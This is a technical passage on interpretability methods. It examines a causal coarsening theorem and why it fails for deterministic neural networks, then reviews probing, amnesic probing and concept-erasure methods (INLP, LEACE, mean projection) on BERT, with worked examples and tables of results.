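The original theorem takes the output as given and groups only its causes. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka and colleagues extended it to group outputs as well, for cases in which the researcher doesn't yet know which features of the output matter. Two outputs belong to the same causal group if they are equally probable whatever value the experimenter sets the cause to, and to the same observational group if they are equally probable given every naturally occurring value of the cause. In a language model, two next tokens would belong to the same causal group if they were equally probable whatever activation the experimenter put at the site.

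According to the extended theorem, the causal partitions of both causes and outputs are almost always coarser than the observational ones. The extension has the same error as the original. Its proof for causes refers to the original proof, and its proof for outputs also fixes the observational partition after deriving an equation that automatically holds for that partition. Chalupka's thesis restates the extension with the corrected conditions.

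The theorem assumes that the output takes finitely many values, which excludes continuous outputs such as income or a logit difference. To handle these, *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* divides the output's range into bins and treats two causes as equivalent if they give every bin the same probability. The corrected proof then applies, with a separate set of α's for each bin.

The theorem holds for any choice of bins, but the groups can depend on that choice. The paper tests this on data from the National Supported Work programme, an American job-training scheme, with the change in participants' income as the output. When the algorithm sorted participants into two clusters, ten bins gave almost the same result as no bins. When it formed four clusters without bins, one contained only people who had not received the training. Only two of the thirteen bin counts tested, 218 and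 435, reproduced such a cluster, and several counts between them did not. The algorithm is partly random, which may explain some of this variation.

The theorem doesn't limit the number of groups. If every activation has a slightly different effect, each one forms its own causal group, and the theorem saves a researcher no experiments. The paper therefore uses a result from graph theory to show that approximate groups exist, in which any sizeable part of a group behaves, on average, much like the whole. However, that result is about P(Y | *x*), the probabilities of Y when *x* is observed, so it applies to the effects of changing *x* only if there is no confounding.

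### Is exact equality the right standard?

Kinney and Watson's main objection concerns the definition of the groups. How coarse a grouping should be, they argue, depends on what someone wants to use it for, and exact equality of probabilities takes no account of this. They illustrate it with invented figures for the effect of smoking on age at death:

| Smoking habit set to | Under 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or over |
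|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 |
| Another brand | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 |
| No smoking | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 |

The causal partition by definition puts Marlboro and other brands in different groups because their effects differ by up to 0.004, although "smoker" and "non-smoker" would be enough for most purposes. For the outputs, the partition is too coarse. It puts dying before 50 and dying at 90 or over in the same group because they are equally probable in every row, although hardly anyone would regard them as equivalent.

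Kinney and Watson's alternative uses a person's utilities, which are numbers for how much the person values each combination of habit and age at death. They calculate the expected utility of each habit, then put the habits with the highest value in one group and the rest in another. With their figures, not smoking has an expected utility of about 1,947, smoking Marlboro 1,772 and smoking other brands 1,729, so the two kinds of smoking go in the same group. They group outputs only if the person values them equally whatever the habit, so early death and late death stay separate.

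They also reanalysed 13,140 weeks of wind and sea-temperature data from the equatorial Pacific. The original method had found four wind patterns, including one linked to El Niño, the periodic warming of that part of the ocean. For an imaginary person who strongly prefers a sea temperature near 26 °C, the new method in effect found two patterns, an extreme form of the El Niño wind pattern and everything else.

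The alternative puts every option except the best into one group, so an option nearly as good as the best is grouped with a disastrous one. If the best option became unavailable, we couldn't use the groups to choose another. The causal partition keeps such options apart, and Chalupka and colleagues show that it is the coarsest grouping that still determines every effect exactly.

Chalupka agrees that such groupings depend on the task, but in his framework researchers express their aims by choosing the output. A researcher who cares only about whether a person reaches 70 can make that the output, and the probabilities then become 0.724, 0.726 and 0.949. This removes the problem of grouping early deaths with late ones, but Marlboro is still in a different group from other brands, now because of a difference of 0.002. In practice, his algorithms would probably merge the two groups, because reliably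 telling 0.724 from 0.726 would take hundreds of thousands of people in each.

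## Why does the theorem give no guarantee for deterministic networks?

Under the corrected theorem, activations with different effects predict different outputs in all systems except a set with zero volume. Deterministic networks all fall into a set with zero volume, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them. The lack of a guarantee doesn't make the conclusion false, but the equations in Chalupka's published proof imply that in some of these networks it is false for nearly every mix of prompts.

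### The theorem's quantities in a network

The prompt takes the place of the hidden event *h*, and the three sets of probabilities become:

| Quantity | In the theorem | In a deterministic network |
|---|---|---|
| γ(*h*) | chance of the hidden event | share of the prompts that are *h* |
| β(*h*, *a*) | chance of the activation, given the hidden event | 1 if prompt *h* produces *a*, otherwise 0 |
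| α(*h*, *a*) | chance of the output, given both | 1 if running *h* with the site set to *a* gives the output, otherwise 0 |

The last row assumes that the output T depends only on the top-ranked token (for example, T = 1 if that token is "Paris"). Then only the γ's, which describe the mix of prompts, can take values between 0 and 1.

With four prompts and four activations, describing a system takes 31 numbers: 16 α's, 12 β's and 3 γ's. A deterministic network fixes the α's and β's at 0 or 1, which leaves only the three γ's free. There are about 16.8 million ways to fix them (2¹⁶ × 4⁴). Each gives a three-dimensional sheet in a 31-dimensional space, so even all the sheets together have zero volume.

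The injectivity theorem also excludes a set of zero volume, but that set lies in the space of a network's weights. For almost all weights, different prompts produce different activations. A deterministic network falls in the set excluded by the coarsening theorem whatever its weights are.

A set of zero volume can still contain systems for which the theorem's conclusion holds. In wirings 1 and 2 of the small network, for example, the causal partition is coarser than the observational one or identical to it. Chalupka's proof also suggests a stronger result than the final theorem, because one step fixes the α's and β's and varies only the γ's. If that step held for all α's and β's, the result would cover every deterministic network, for almost all mixes of prompts.

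### Two activations that no mix of prompts can separate

In wiring 3, the output is the XOR of *u* from the second route and *v* from the site. Activations 00 and 11 both predict an output of 0. The proof writes the equality of two predictions as a polynomial equation in the γ's, then requires at least one mix for which the polynomial isn't zero.

For 00 and 11, the polynomial has 16 terms, one for each ordered pair of prompts. A term is zero unless one prompt in the pair produces 00 and the other produces 11, which leaves two terms. With α as the chance of an output of 0, as in Chalupka's thesis, they are

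γ(00) γ(11) × 1 − γ(00) γ(11) × 1 = γ(00) × γ(11) × (1 − 1) = 0.

(If α is the probability that the output is 1, the last bracket is 0 − 0.) The polynomial is therefore zero for every mix of prompts.

However, the effects of 00 and 11 are equal only if *u* is 1 on exactly half of the prompts. For any other mix of the four prompts, neither partition is coarser than the other.

The evenly split mixes form a flat slice through the three-dimensional space of mixes, so they have no volume. Coarsening therefore fails for almost all mixes in this network, the reverse of what one would expect from the theorem. However, a researcher who deliberately balances the prompts could easily end up with one of the exceptional mixes.

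The predictions stay equal because each activation comes from only one prompt, so it predicts the output on that prompt however common the prompt is. The proof relies on changing the mix of prompts to separate the predictions, but here that changes only the effects.

### The step that fails

Chalupka and colleagues, in the original proof, vary the β's instead of the γ's. To show that their polynomial isn't always zero, they choose a hidden event *h*\* that produces both activations. As printed, the proof gives each activation probability 1, which is impossible, but one half each would work. The polynomial then reduces to

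γ(*h*\*)² × ¼ × [α(*h*\*, *a*) − α(*h*\*, *a*′)],

which is nonzero if *h*\* has positive probability and the two activations act differently with it. In a deterministic network, no prompt can play the part of *h*\*, because each prompt produces one activation with certainty.

The thesis starts from equal γ's. If the polynomial is zero there, Chalupka picks a positive term and a negative term and moves a little probability from one hidden event to another, expecting the terms to stop canceling. In wiring 3, both terms contain the same product, γ(00) × γ(11), so any such move changes them equally. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* repeats this step with specific numbers, raising one hidden event's probability by half and cutting another's by half. With four prompts, these probabilities become 3/8 and 1/8, so both terms have size 3/64 and still cancel.

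The shorter argument in the previous section puts all the probability on one hidden event for which the α's differ. In a network, this would mean running the same prompt every time, so at least one of the two activations would never occur.

All these arguments rely on the overlap condition, which requires a hidden event that could have led to either activation. The bars example meets this condition because when the hidden events produce a horizontal bar, it can appear anywhere, so the same events can produce many different images.

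Determinism also rules out Chalupka's explanation for why two activations predict the same output. He assumes that they do so because they have the same α's and the same β's. In a deterministic network, a prompt that produces *a* has a β of 1 for *a* and 0 for every other activation. No two activations that occur can have the same β's, so the confounding partition puts each in its own group, and any that predict the same output must do so for another reason.

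Chalupka and colleagues modelled their theorem on the faithfulness assumption, which has the same weakness. *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, by Li, Dai and colleagues, shows that faithfulness always fails when some variables completely determine others. Suppose X causes Y, Y causes Z, and X fixes Y exactly. Once we know X, Y can't vary, so Y is statistically independent of Z given X, even though Y causes Z. In a network, the prompt fixes the activation in the same way.

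Li and colleagues recover causal graphs from such data by searching among the graphs that fit them for the one with the fewest arrows. This doesn't solve the problem here, because a network's graph is already known and the open question is which activations have the same effect.

### When exactly does coarsening fail?

The same equations give an exact condition for any deterministic network with finitely many prompts and a binary output. Take two activations, *a* and *a*′. No prompt produces both, so the polynomial for equal predictions becomes

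Σ γ(*k*) γ(*l*) × [T(*l*) − T(*k*)] = 0,

where *l* runs over the prompts that produce *a*, *k* runs over those that produce *a*′, and T(*l*) and T(*k*) are the outputs on ordinary runs. Each pair of prompts contributes a different product of γ's, so the terms can't cancel for every mix. The sum is zero for every mix only if each bracket is zero, which means that all the prompts behind both activations have the same output. If any bracket is nonzero, the predictions differ for almost all mixes.

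The condition for equal effects is

Σ γ(*h*) × [α(*h*, *a*) − α(*h*, *a*′)] = 0,

where *h* runs over all the prompts. This holds for every mix only if the two activations are equal on every prompt. Otherwise the effects differ for almost all mixes.

Coarsening therefore fails for almost all mixes if there are two activations such that:

- every prompt that produces either of them leads to the same output, and
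- on at least one prompt, patching in one activation gives a different output from patching in the other.

If no such pair exists, coarsening holds for almost all mixes. The same condition applies when T is the top-ranked token itself, which can take many values, because the argument works for each token separately.

Wirings 1 and 2 contain no such pair, since activations that predict the same output also have the same effect on every prompt. Wiring 3 has two (00 with 11, and 01 with 10), and wiring 4 has one (00 with 11). Coarsening always holds at a site without a bypass, because the output depends only on the activation.

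If different prompts always give different activations, any two prompts with the same output meet the first part of the condition. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost always give different final activations at the last token, but experimenters often patch at middle layers. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* extends the result to each layer separately. At a given layer, either some pair of prompts gives the same activation whatever the weights are, as happens before the first layer, or every pair gives different activations for almost all weights. Nikolaou and colleagues also found no two prompts with the same activation in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where the closest two activations they found were 0.129 apart.

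For example, suppose a model continues both "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". Coarsening then requires the two activations at "in" to have exactly the same effect when patched into any prompt in the set. The same must be true of every other pair of prompts that the model continues with the same word. A single exception makes coarsening fail, and a researcher can look for one by patching two such activations into the same third prompt.

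The failure may be small, however. The effects of two activations can differ by at most the share of prompts on which they act differently. If that share is one in a thousand, and all the prompts are equally common, their effects differ by at most 0.001. The condition shows whether the exact partitions disagree, but it doesn't measure whether the disagreement is large enough to matter.

### If the output is a sampled token

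If T is instead the token that a chatbot samples from the softmax probabilities, the α's lie between 0 and 1, but the β's are still 0 or 1. If only one prompt produces an activation, that activation predicts exactly the probabilities that the model computes for the prompt.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) extend the injectivity theorem from final activations to next-token probabilities, which almost never match for two different prompts. The extension is part of *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, which studies how to recover a hidden system prompt from the responses it produced. Most of the original proof carries over, but the proof also needs one choice of weights for which the two prompts give different probabilities. Hu and colleagues construct weights that make one token rank first after one prompt and a different token rank first after the other. Their result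 has the same limits as the original, including the assumption that activations are exact real numbers.

With a sampled token as the output, each activation therefore forms its own observational group. Any causal partition is coarser than this one, so the theorem's conclusion is true but uninformative. A researcher who tests one activation from each observational group has to test every activation.

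Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.91 after "The Eiffel Tower is in" and 0.88 after "The Louvre is in". The two activations are in the same observational group if T is the top-ranked token, but not if T is the sampled token, because the probabilities differ. Using the top-ranked token makes the groups large enough to reduce the number of experiments needed, but activations in the same group may have different effects. Using the sampled token avoids this problem only by making every group as small as possible.

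A logit difference behaves like the sampled token, since two prompts will rarely give exactly the same value. Sorting the values into bins, as *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* does with income, creates the same problem as using the top-ranked token. For example, recording only whether "Paris" scores higher than "Rome" gives a binary output that the prompt completely determines.

### Adding noise to the output

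Although the theorem is about probabilities, adding some randomness to the network is not enough to restore its guarantee. Suppose the output of wiring 3 flips with probability 0.1 on every run, and *u* is again 1 on 70% of prompts. Activations 00 and 11 still predict the same thing, an output of 1 with probability 0.1. But setting the site to each of them has different effects. Setting it to 00 gives an output of 1 with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and setting it to 11 gives an output of 1 with probability 0.34.

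If the chance of a flip varies from prompt to prompt, the predictions for the two activations will generally differ, for example 0.10 and 0.12. The same is true with a sampled token. Noise in the output changes the α's but not the β's, so it can't create the missing overlap.

### Adding noise at the site

Noise at the site does create overlap, because any prompt can then lead to any activation. In wiring 3, suppose each prompt produces its own activation with probability 0.97 and each of the other three with probability 0.01. If *v* is 1 on half of the prompts, independently of *u*, the probabilities are:

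| Activation | P(T = 1) when it occurs in a noisy run | P(T = 1) when an experimenter sets it |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.045 | 0.7 |
| 01 | 0.955 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.991 | 0.7 |
| 11 | 0.009 | 0.3 |

The causal partition is now coarser than the observational one, but only because all four predictions differ, which again puts each activation in its own observational group. A researcher with limited data would probably merge 00 with 11 because their predictions, 0.045 and 0.009, are close, even though their effects are 0.7 and 0.3.

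More noise brings the predictions closer to the effects. If the activation is completely random and independent of the prompt, the two columns are identical, because every run is a patching experiment in which the site's value is chosen at random.

In a real model, noise strong enough to hide the prompt also damages the predictions. Bell (2026) measured this trade-off in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, in work on protecting users whose activations a company stores. Bell added Gaussian noise to the last token's activation at a single layer and tested whether an attacker who knew the noise distribution could pick out the original prompt from a large set. None of the 1,536 noise settings gave both moderate privacy and moderately good predictions.

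In one setting for Mistral-7B, an attacker who looked for the nearest stored activation found the right prompt only 7% of the time, while one who took the shape of the noise into account found it every time. The noise also changed the model's predictions a great deal, by an average of about 7 nats (a unit used here for how far apart two probability distributions are).

Bell also proves that for a fixed drop in prediction quality, Gaussian noise always leaves some direction in which activations remain easy to tell apart, and more so in wider models. This is a worst-case result, and two similar prompts may need much less noise than it implies. But a causal partition compares all activations, including those from very different prompts. Bell got both moderate privacy and moderate prediction quality from a transformer with a different architecture, though it was a somewhat worse language model.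 That transformer was trained from scratch, so the result doesn't help a researcher who wants to study an existing model.

### Using a site that loses information

Overlap can also exist without noise, if the site leaves out what the bypass carries. Suppose the site in wiring 3 stores *v* and an irrelevant bit *w*, a fair coin flip independent of *u* and *v*, but does not store *u*. We can then treat *u* alone as the hidden event. Each activation can occur with either value of *u*, and activations that differ only in *w* have the same α's and β's. They predict the same output and have the same effect, so testing one of them is enough. Chalupka had this situation in mind.

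Redefining the hidden event doesn't help with the original wiring 3, where the site also stores *u*. Activation 00 occurs only when *u* is 0, and 11 only when *u* is 1, so no value of *u* can produce both.

Transformers rarely lose information in this way. Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts with the same activation after compressing models' weights to 8 or 4 bits. Rounding the activations to 4 bits does give a few pairs of prompts the same activation, but all the other prompts still have no overlap. Reading only one direction of the activation doesn't usually create overlap either. Two different activations have the same value along a direction only if that direction is at right angles to the difference between them, so a randomly chosen direction gives different values for any finite set of distinct activations.

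The activation at an earlier token does leave out part of the prompt, because it can't depend on the words that follow. "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" have the same activation at "Tower", and either ending could follow another landmark. This gives overlap for the ending but not for the landmark, because information about the landmark can also reach the output from "Eiffel", and in ordinary runs that information always agrees with the activation at "Tower".

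### Accepting approximate groups

Wiring 3 also violates the weaker requirement that activations with similar predictions have similar effects, even if not equal ones. Activations 00 and 11 have identical predictions, but their effects differ by more than any useful tolerance would allow: 0.4 when *u* is 1 on 70% of prompts, and 0.98 when *u* is 1 on 99%.

Approximate groups are safe to use if activations that predict the same output act differently on only a small share of prompts, since that share limits how much their effects can differ. A researcher can't check this from ordinary runs, which don't show what an activation from one prompt does on another. They would need to patch a random sample of activations from each group into a random sample of prompts.

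## Do models store information they never use?

In wiring 1 of the small network, the site holds information that a probe can decode but the network never uses. Before most probing work moved to transformers, researchers were already asking whether trained networks also store such information.

### Tasks in which a property cannot help

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on tasks for which a chosen property was useless, then probed the models for that property. The basic task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. From the 392,702 training pairs in MultiNLI, a standard dataset, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in these pairs, so it couldn't help a model choose between the three answers. For comparison, they trained the same models on the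 same number of pairs from the full dataset. They then probed both sets of models on separate sentences, half in the past tense and half in the present.

They repeated this for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. These are the results for a recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its internal states:

| Property | Probe accuracy if the property was constant in training (%) | Probe accuracy if it varied (%) |
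|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.79 | 82.93 |
| Subject number | 78.81 | 79.53 |
| Object number | 75.48 | 76.11 |

Guessing would score 50%. Memorised vocabulary can't explain the results, because the verbs and nouns that determined the labels were different in the test sentences.

Much of the information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had been trained on other text. When the network started from random vectors instead and trained on all of MultiNLI, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.48% to 61.40%. But even with random vectors, keeping tense constant made little difference (63.07%, compared with 63.75% when tense varied).

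In an artificial version of the task, a model had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a *c* later in half of the strings, chosen at random. A probe identified which strings contained a *c* far more accurately than chance, and it did better on models with larger sentence vectors. Models with spare capacity apparently keep details that their task doesn't require.

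None of these models was a transformer. A model may also use a property that couldn't have helped it in training. If every training sentence is in the past tense, training doesn't push the model to rely on tense or to ignore it, so a sentence in the present tense might still change its answer. Finding out requires removing the property from the activations and observing the output.

### Amnesic probing

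Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They removed properties by iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which researchers had first developed to remove bias from models:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project the activations so that they no longer vary along the directions the classifier reads.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations, project out its directions too, and repeat until a new classifier does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.

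For a single direction *w*, the projection is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w* / *w* · *w*) *w*

If *h* = (3, 1) and *w* = (1, 1), then *h* · *w* is 4 and *w* · *w* is 2, so *h*′ = (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1). The new activation has no component along *w*, so this classifier gives the same answer whatever the original activation was.

Elazar and colleagues first applied INLP after BERT's last layer, where only the final step of predicting a word remains. In this experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so BERT mostly needed to repeat it and was right about 94% of the time.

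Any change to the activations might lower this accuracy, so the experiment had two controls. One removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. If that lowered accuracy as much as erasing the property did, the drop would not be evidence that BERT used the property. The other attached the true label to each erased activation and retrained the final step to use it. If accuracy recovered, the missing label was enough to explain the drop.

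| Property | Directions removed, out of 768 | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction after erasure (%) | After removing random directions (%) | After restoring the label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.00 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.50 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.34 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.53 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
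| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.12 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.09 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

Before erasure, word prediction was 94.12% for the first three properties and 94.00% for the others, which came from a different dataset.

A probe found the start of a phrase with 85.12% accuracy, compared with 59.25% for always guessing the more common label. But erasing that information changed the model's word-prediction accuracy only from 94.00% to 94.21%. Erasing information about the 45 part-of-speech tags reduced accuracy from 94.12% to 12.31%. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it to 56.47%.

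A second experiment hid the word that BERT had to predict. Erasing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags reduced accuracy on conjunctions from 78.01% to 4.28%, but accuracy on nouns only from 42.91% to 34.26%. BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final". These errors are what we would expect if the erasure removed part of speech, because grammar restricts where a conjunction or an article can go much more than it restricts which noun comes next.

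The result for dependency is much weaker. INLP removed 738 of the 768 directions, and removing 738 random ones was almost as harmful. Only about 5 of the 87 points of accuracy lost were due to the choice of directions. When BERT couldn't see the word, the erasure and the random control both left accuracy at 4.67%. Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency information is important for word prediction, but this experiment is little evidence for that, because only 30 directions were left.

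Restoring a label is also a lenient test, because the retrained step can learn to use a label that BERT never used before. Retraining with an added label raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even without an erasure, so the 92.68% for the 45 tags is about 5 points short of a full recovery.

Elazar and colleagues found no relation between how well a probe predicts a property and how much erasing that property matters. The rank correlation was about 0.09 (p = 0.871), but with only six properties, it would have had to exceed 0.8 to be statistically significant. The correlation also depends on the measure, and rises to about 0.58 in the same table if we count only the damage beyond that from erasing the random directions. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that a property can be easy to decode and still make no difference at this site.

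### Correlated features and nonlinear traces

The random control can't detect whether INLP has also removed features that merely correlate with the property. INLP removes whatever features its classifiers use, and Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that classifiers can use correlated features even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

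The proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, where the sign of the first gives a person's profession and the sign of the second gives their gender. The women are at (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and the men are at (−1, −1) and (1, −3). A boundary that uses only the gender number separates the women from the men with a margin of 1. A boundary that uses the sum of both numbers also separates them, with a margin of 1.41, so training selects the sum.

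INLP then projects out the direction (1, 1), which moves both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (0, 0). The people at these two points have different professions, but a classifier that uses only the profession number now gives them the same prediction, so its accuracy falls even though it never used gender.

Kumar and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. They trained classifiers on data in which a concept was constant, so that they would not learn to use it, then applied INLP to remove that concept. On MultiNLI, the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never", and accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever the concept and the answer were correlated in the data given to INLP. On two sets of tweets, the concepts were the writer's gender and race, and accuracy fell below 60%.

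Stopping INLP early could be worse. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words, which were more likely to appear in longer sentences. By the time the classifier's accuracy began to drop, its answers depended more on sentence length than they had before INLP.

A researcher using amnesic probing would therefore conclude that these classifiers used the concept. Kumar and colleagues count any drop in accuracy as evidence of use, whereas Elazar and colleagues also require the drop to be larger than in the random control. That requirement would probably not have changed the conclusion, because removing a few random directions is unlikely to remove the correlated features that INLP targets.

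INLP can also remove too little, because it stops when linear classifiers can no longer predict the property. Elazar and colleagues used it to erase the 12 part-of-speech tags from one layer of BERT, then trained new probes on the layers above. When they erased the tags from any of the first seven layers, probe accuracy in later layers was only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. The later layers had made the tags linearly readable again from information INLP had left behind.

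Projecting activations to erase a property usually leaves plenty of information about it. If every prompt has its own activation, the projected activation will normally still determine the prompt, and therefore the property, so "erased" can only mean that a specified kind of probe no longer predicts the property.

### Erasing with fewer directions

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every label. The "if" part holds because, with a convex loss such as the usual logarithmic one, a linear probe's average loss on the examples with a given label is at least its loss on their average activation. If all the averages are the same, the probe therefore can't do better than one that gives the same answer every time.

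To erase a yes-or-no label, it is therefore enough to make two averages equal. Let *d* be the difference between them. Mean projection, a method from 2022, removes the direction *d*:

*h*′ = *h* − *d* (*d* · *h*) / (*d* · *d*)

LEACE also subtracts a multiple of *d*, but it calculates the multiple differently. If μ is the average of all activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in an activation vary together, the formula for a yes-or-no label reduces to

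*h*′ = *h* − *d* (*d*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ)) / (*d*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *d*)

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The second is random, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The first is the second plus the label, which is +1 or −1. Mean projection sets the first number to 0. LEACE sets it equal to the second number, which removes only the label. Linear probes can't predict the label after either method, but the average squared change is 2 for mean projection and 1 for LEACE. Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear map, with or without an added constant, can erase the label with a smaller average squared change.

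With more than two labels, mean projection takes the average activation for each label, subtracts the average for all the others, and projects out all the resulting directions at once. If the matrix D has these differences as its columns, and D⁺ is its pseudoinverse, then *h*′ = *h* − DD⁺*h*. The general LEACE formula is

*h*′ = *h* − W⁺PW(*h* − μ)

W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions that correlate with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

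Neither method erases information that only a nonlinear probe can read. Suppose an activation stores two independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the label is their XOR. The average activation is then the same for both labels, so LEACE changes nothing, although a probe with a hidden layer can recover the label perfectly. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general method can hide a property from nonlinear probes without destroying much other information.

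The guarantee also applies only to the data as a whole. Average activations can be equal across a property's values overall but differ within each class of another task, if those differences point in opposite directions and cancel. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a paper on conditional leakage, therefore distinguishes LEACE's global guarantee from a stricter condition that must hold within each class.

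### Repeating the experiment

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated amnesic probing on BERT with all three methods. Each entry gives BERT's word prediction accuracy after erasure, then its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. The unmodified model's accuracy was 94.12%.

| Property | INLP (%) | Mean projection (%) | LEACE (%) |
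|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 8.74 / 4.67 | 79.49 / 93.98 | 86.82 / 93.71 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.60 / 4.86 | 65.39 / 93.85 | 70.96 / 94.01 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 72.95 / 90.21 | 86.87 / 94.05 | 90.18 / 93.95 |

In this rerun, INLP needed more rounds than before to erase the 45 tags, and removing random directions did more damage than the erasure. The rerun therefore did not reproduce the original result for those tags, 12.31% against 56.47%. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the discrepancy mainly to randomness in how INLP trains its classifiers.

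The newer methods removed at most 45 directions. For all three properties, erasing the property did more harm than removing random directions. Erasing the 45 tags caused a drop of 23 points with LEACE and 29 with mean projection, compared with 82 in the original experiment, so most of the original drop probably came from damage to other information.

Some of the remaining drop may also come from how much erasure changes the activations, because the random control matches the number of directions removed but not the size of the change. When BERT couldn't see the word, activations after random removal had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the originals (1 would mean no change in direction). After erasing the 45 tags, the similarity was 0.78 with mean projection and 0.86 with LEACE. A stricter control would remove directions along which the activations vary as much as they do along the erased ones.

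Dobrzeniecka and colleagues couldn't obtain the data for phrase boundaries, so the best-known case of unused information still rests on the original experiment. Excess damage from INLP can't explain that result, because it would have lowered accuracy, and accuracy didn't fall. But INLP may have left some of the phrase-boundary information behind.

### Completeness and selectivity

An erasure should remove all of the target property and nothing else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turned these two aims into scores, using separate probes that play no part in the erasure:

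- Completeness is 1 if the probe for the erased property gives every label the same probability afterwards, and 0 if it is certain of one label. For two labels, it equals 1 minus twice the distance of either probability from 0.5. A probe that still gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 means a completeness of 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2.
- Selectivity is 1 if the probe for some other property gives the same probabilities as before, and falls towards 0 as they shift. (Hewitt and Liang's score for control tasks has the same name but measures something else.)

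Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either is low. For instance, an intervention that changes nothing has perfect selectivity but little or no completeness.

Canby and colleagues tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the verb should agree with "boy". They changed the number of the subject and checked that the number of the nearer noun, "keys", stayed as it was. Besides erasing the subject's number, they tried to switch it from singular to plural or the reverse. For switching, completeness measures how close the probe comes to certainty in the new value. These are the scores in the last layer:

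| Method | Aim | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | erase | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE, a search for the fewest directions to remove | erase | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | switch | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM, which follows a nonlinear probe's gradient | switch | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but moves the activation across their boundaries instead of onto them. So the difference in completeness between 0.33 and 1.00 must come mostly from where each method moves the activation, not from a failure to find the right directions.

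Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure has no natural end point. An English subject is either singular or plural, so no sentence produces the activation that erasure is supposed to create. The probes that measured how complete the erasure was had therefore never been trained on anything like it. For the same reason, *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, applies LEACE only to medical symptoms, which can be absent, whereas changing an occupation means replacing it with another.

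A low score may therefore reflect the probes as much as the erasure. But the rest of the network, like those probes, was trained only on ordinary activations, so if the probes can still find a number in the erased activation, later layers may too. Canby and colleagues did not test LEACE, whose guarantee covers linear probes trained after the erasure, but not probes or layers trained beforehand.

No method was reliable in every layer. The nonlinear methods scored highest in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, while the two erasure methods came last in nearly every layer.

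### When erasing a property changes nothing

Ravichander and colleagues argue that if a model keeps its accuracy after someone suppresses a property, the model doesn't need that property. Barez and colleagues warn that it may still use it, because redundant copies or other routes can preserve the behaviour. Both are right, since a model can use something it doesn't need. Even when the erasure is complete, an unchanged output has three possible explanations, and further erasures can help to separate them:

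| Explanation | Erase at an earlier layer | Erase here and wherever there is a copy |
|---|---|---|
| The network never uses the property | no change | no change |
| It uses the property only before this layer | change | no change, if every copy is at this layer or later |
| It uses the property but has a backup | may change | change |

Information can remain in the residual stream after the model has used it, because the stream keeps whatever later layers don't remove. If an experiment removes the information, a copy may remain in other directions of the same activation or at other positions, or later layers may compensate for the loss.

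If a network has a backup copy of a property, erasing one copy may not change the output even though the network uses that copy, but patching can still reveal the use. Suppose the site and a second route each carry a copy of the bit *u*, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Erasing the site's copy by setting it to 0 never changes the output, because the other copy still equals *u*. But patching the site's copy to 1 on a prompt where *u* is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, so the network does use that copy.

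The least likely explanation for the phrase-boundary result in BERT is that the model never uses the information. The main experiment erased this information after the last layer, so no later layer could compensate and no other position could supply it. Any backup had to be in the same activation, in a form that linear classifiers couldn't read. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the final step only, since it didn't test the layers before it.

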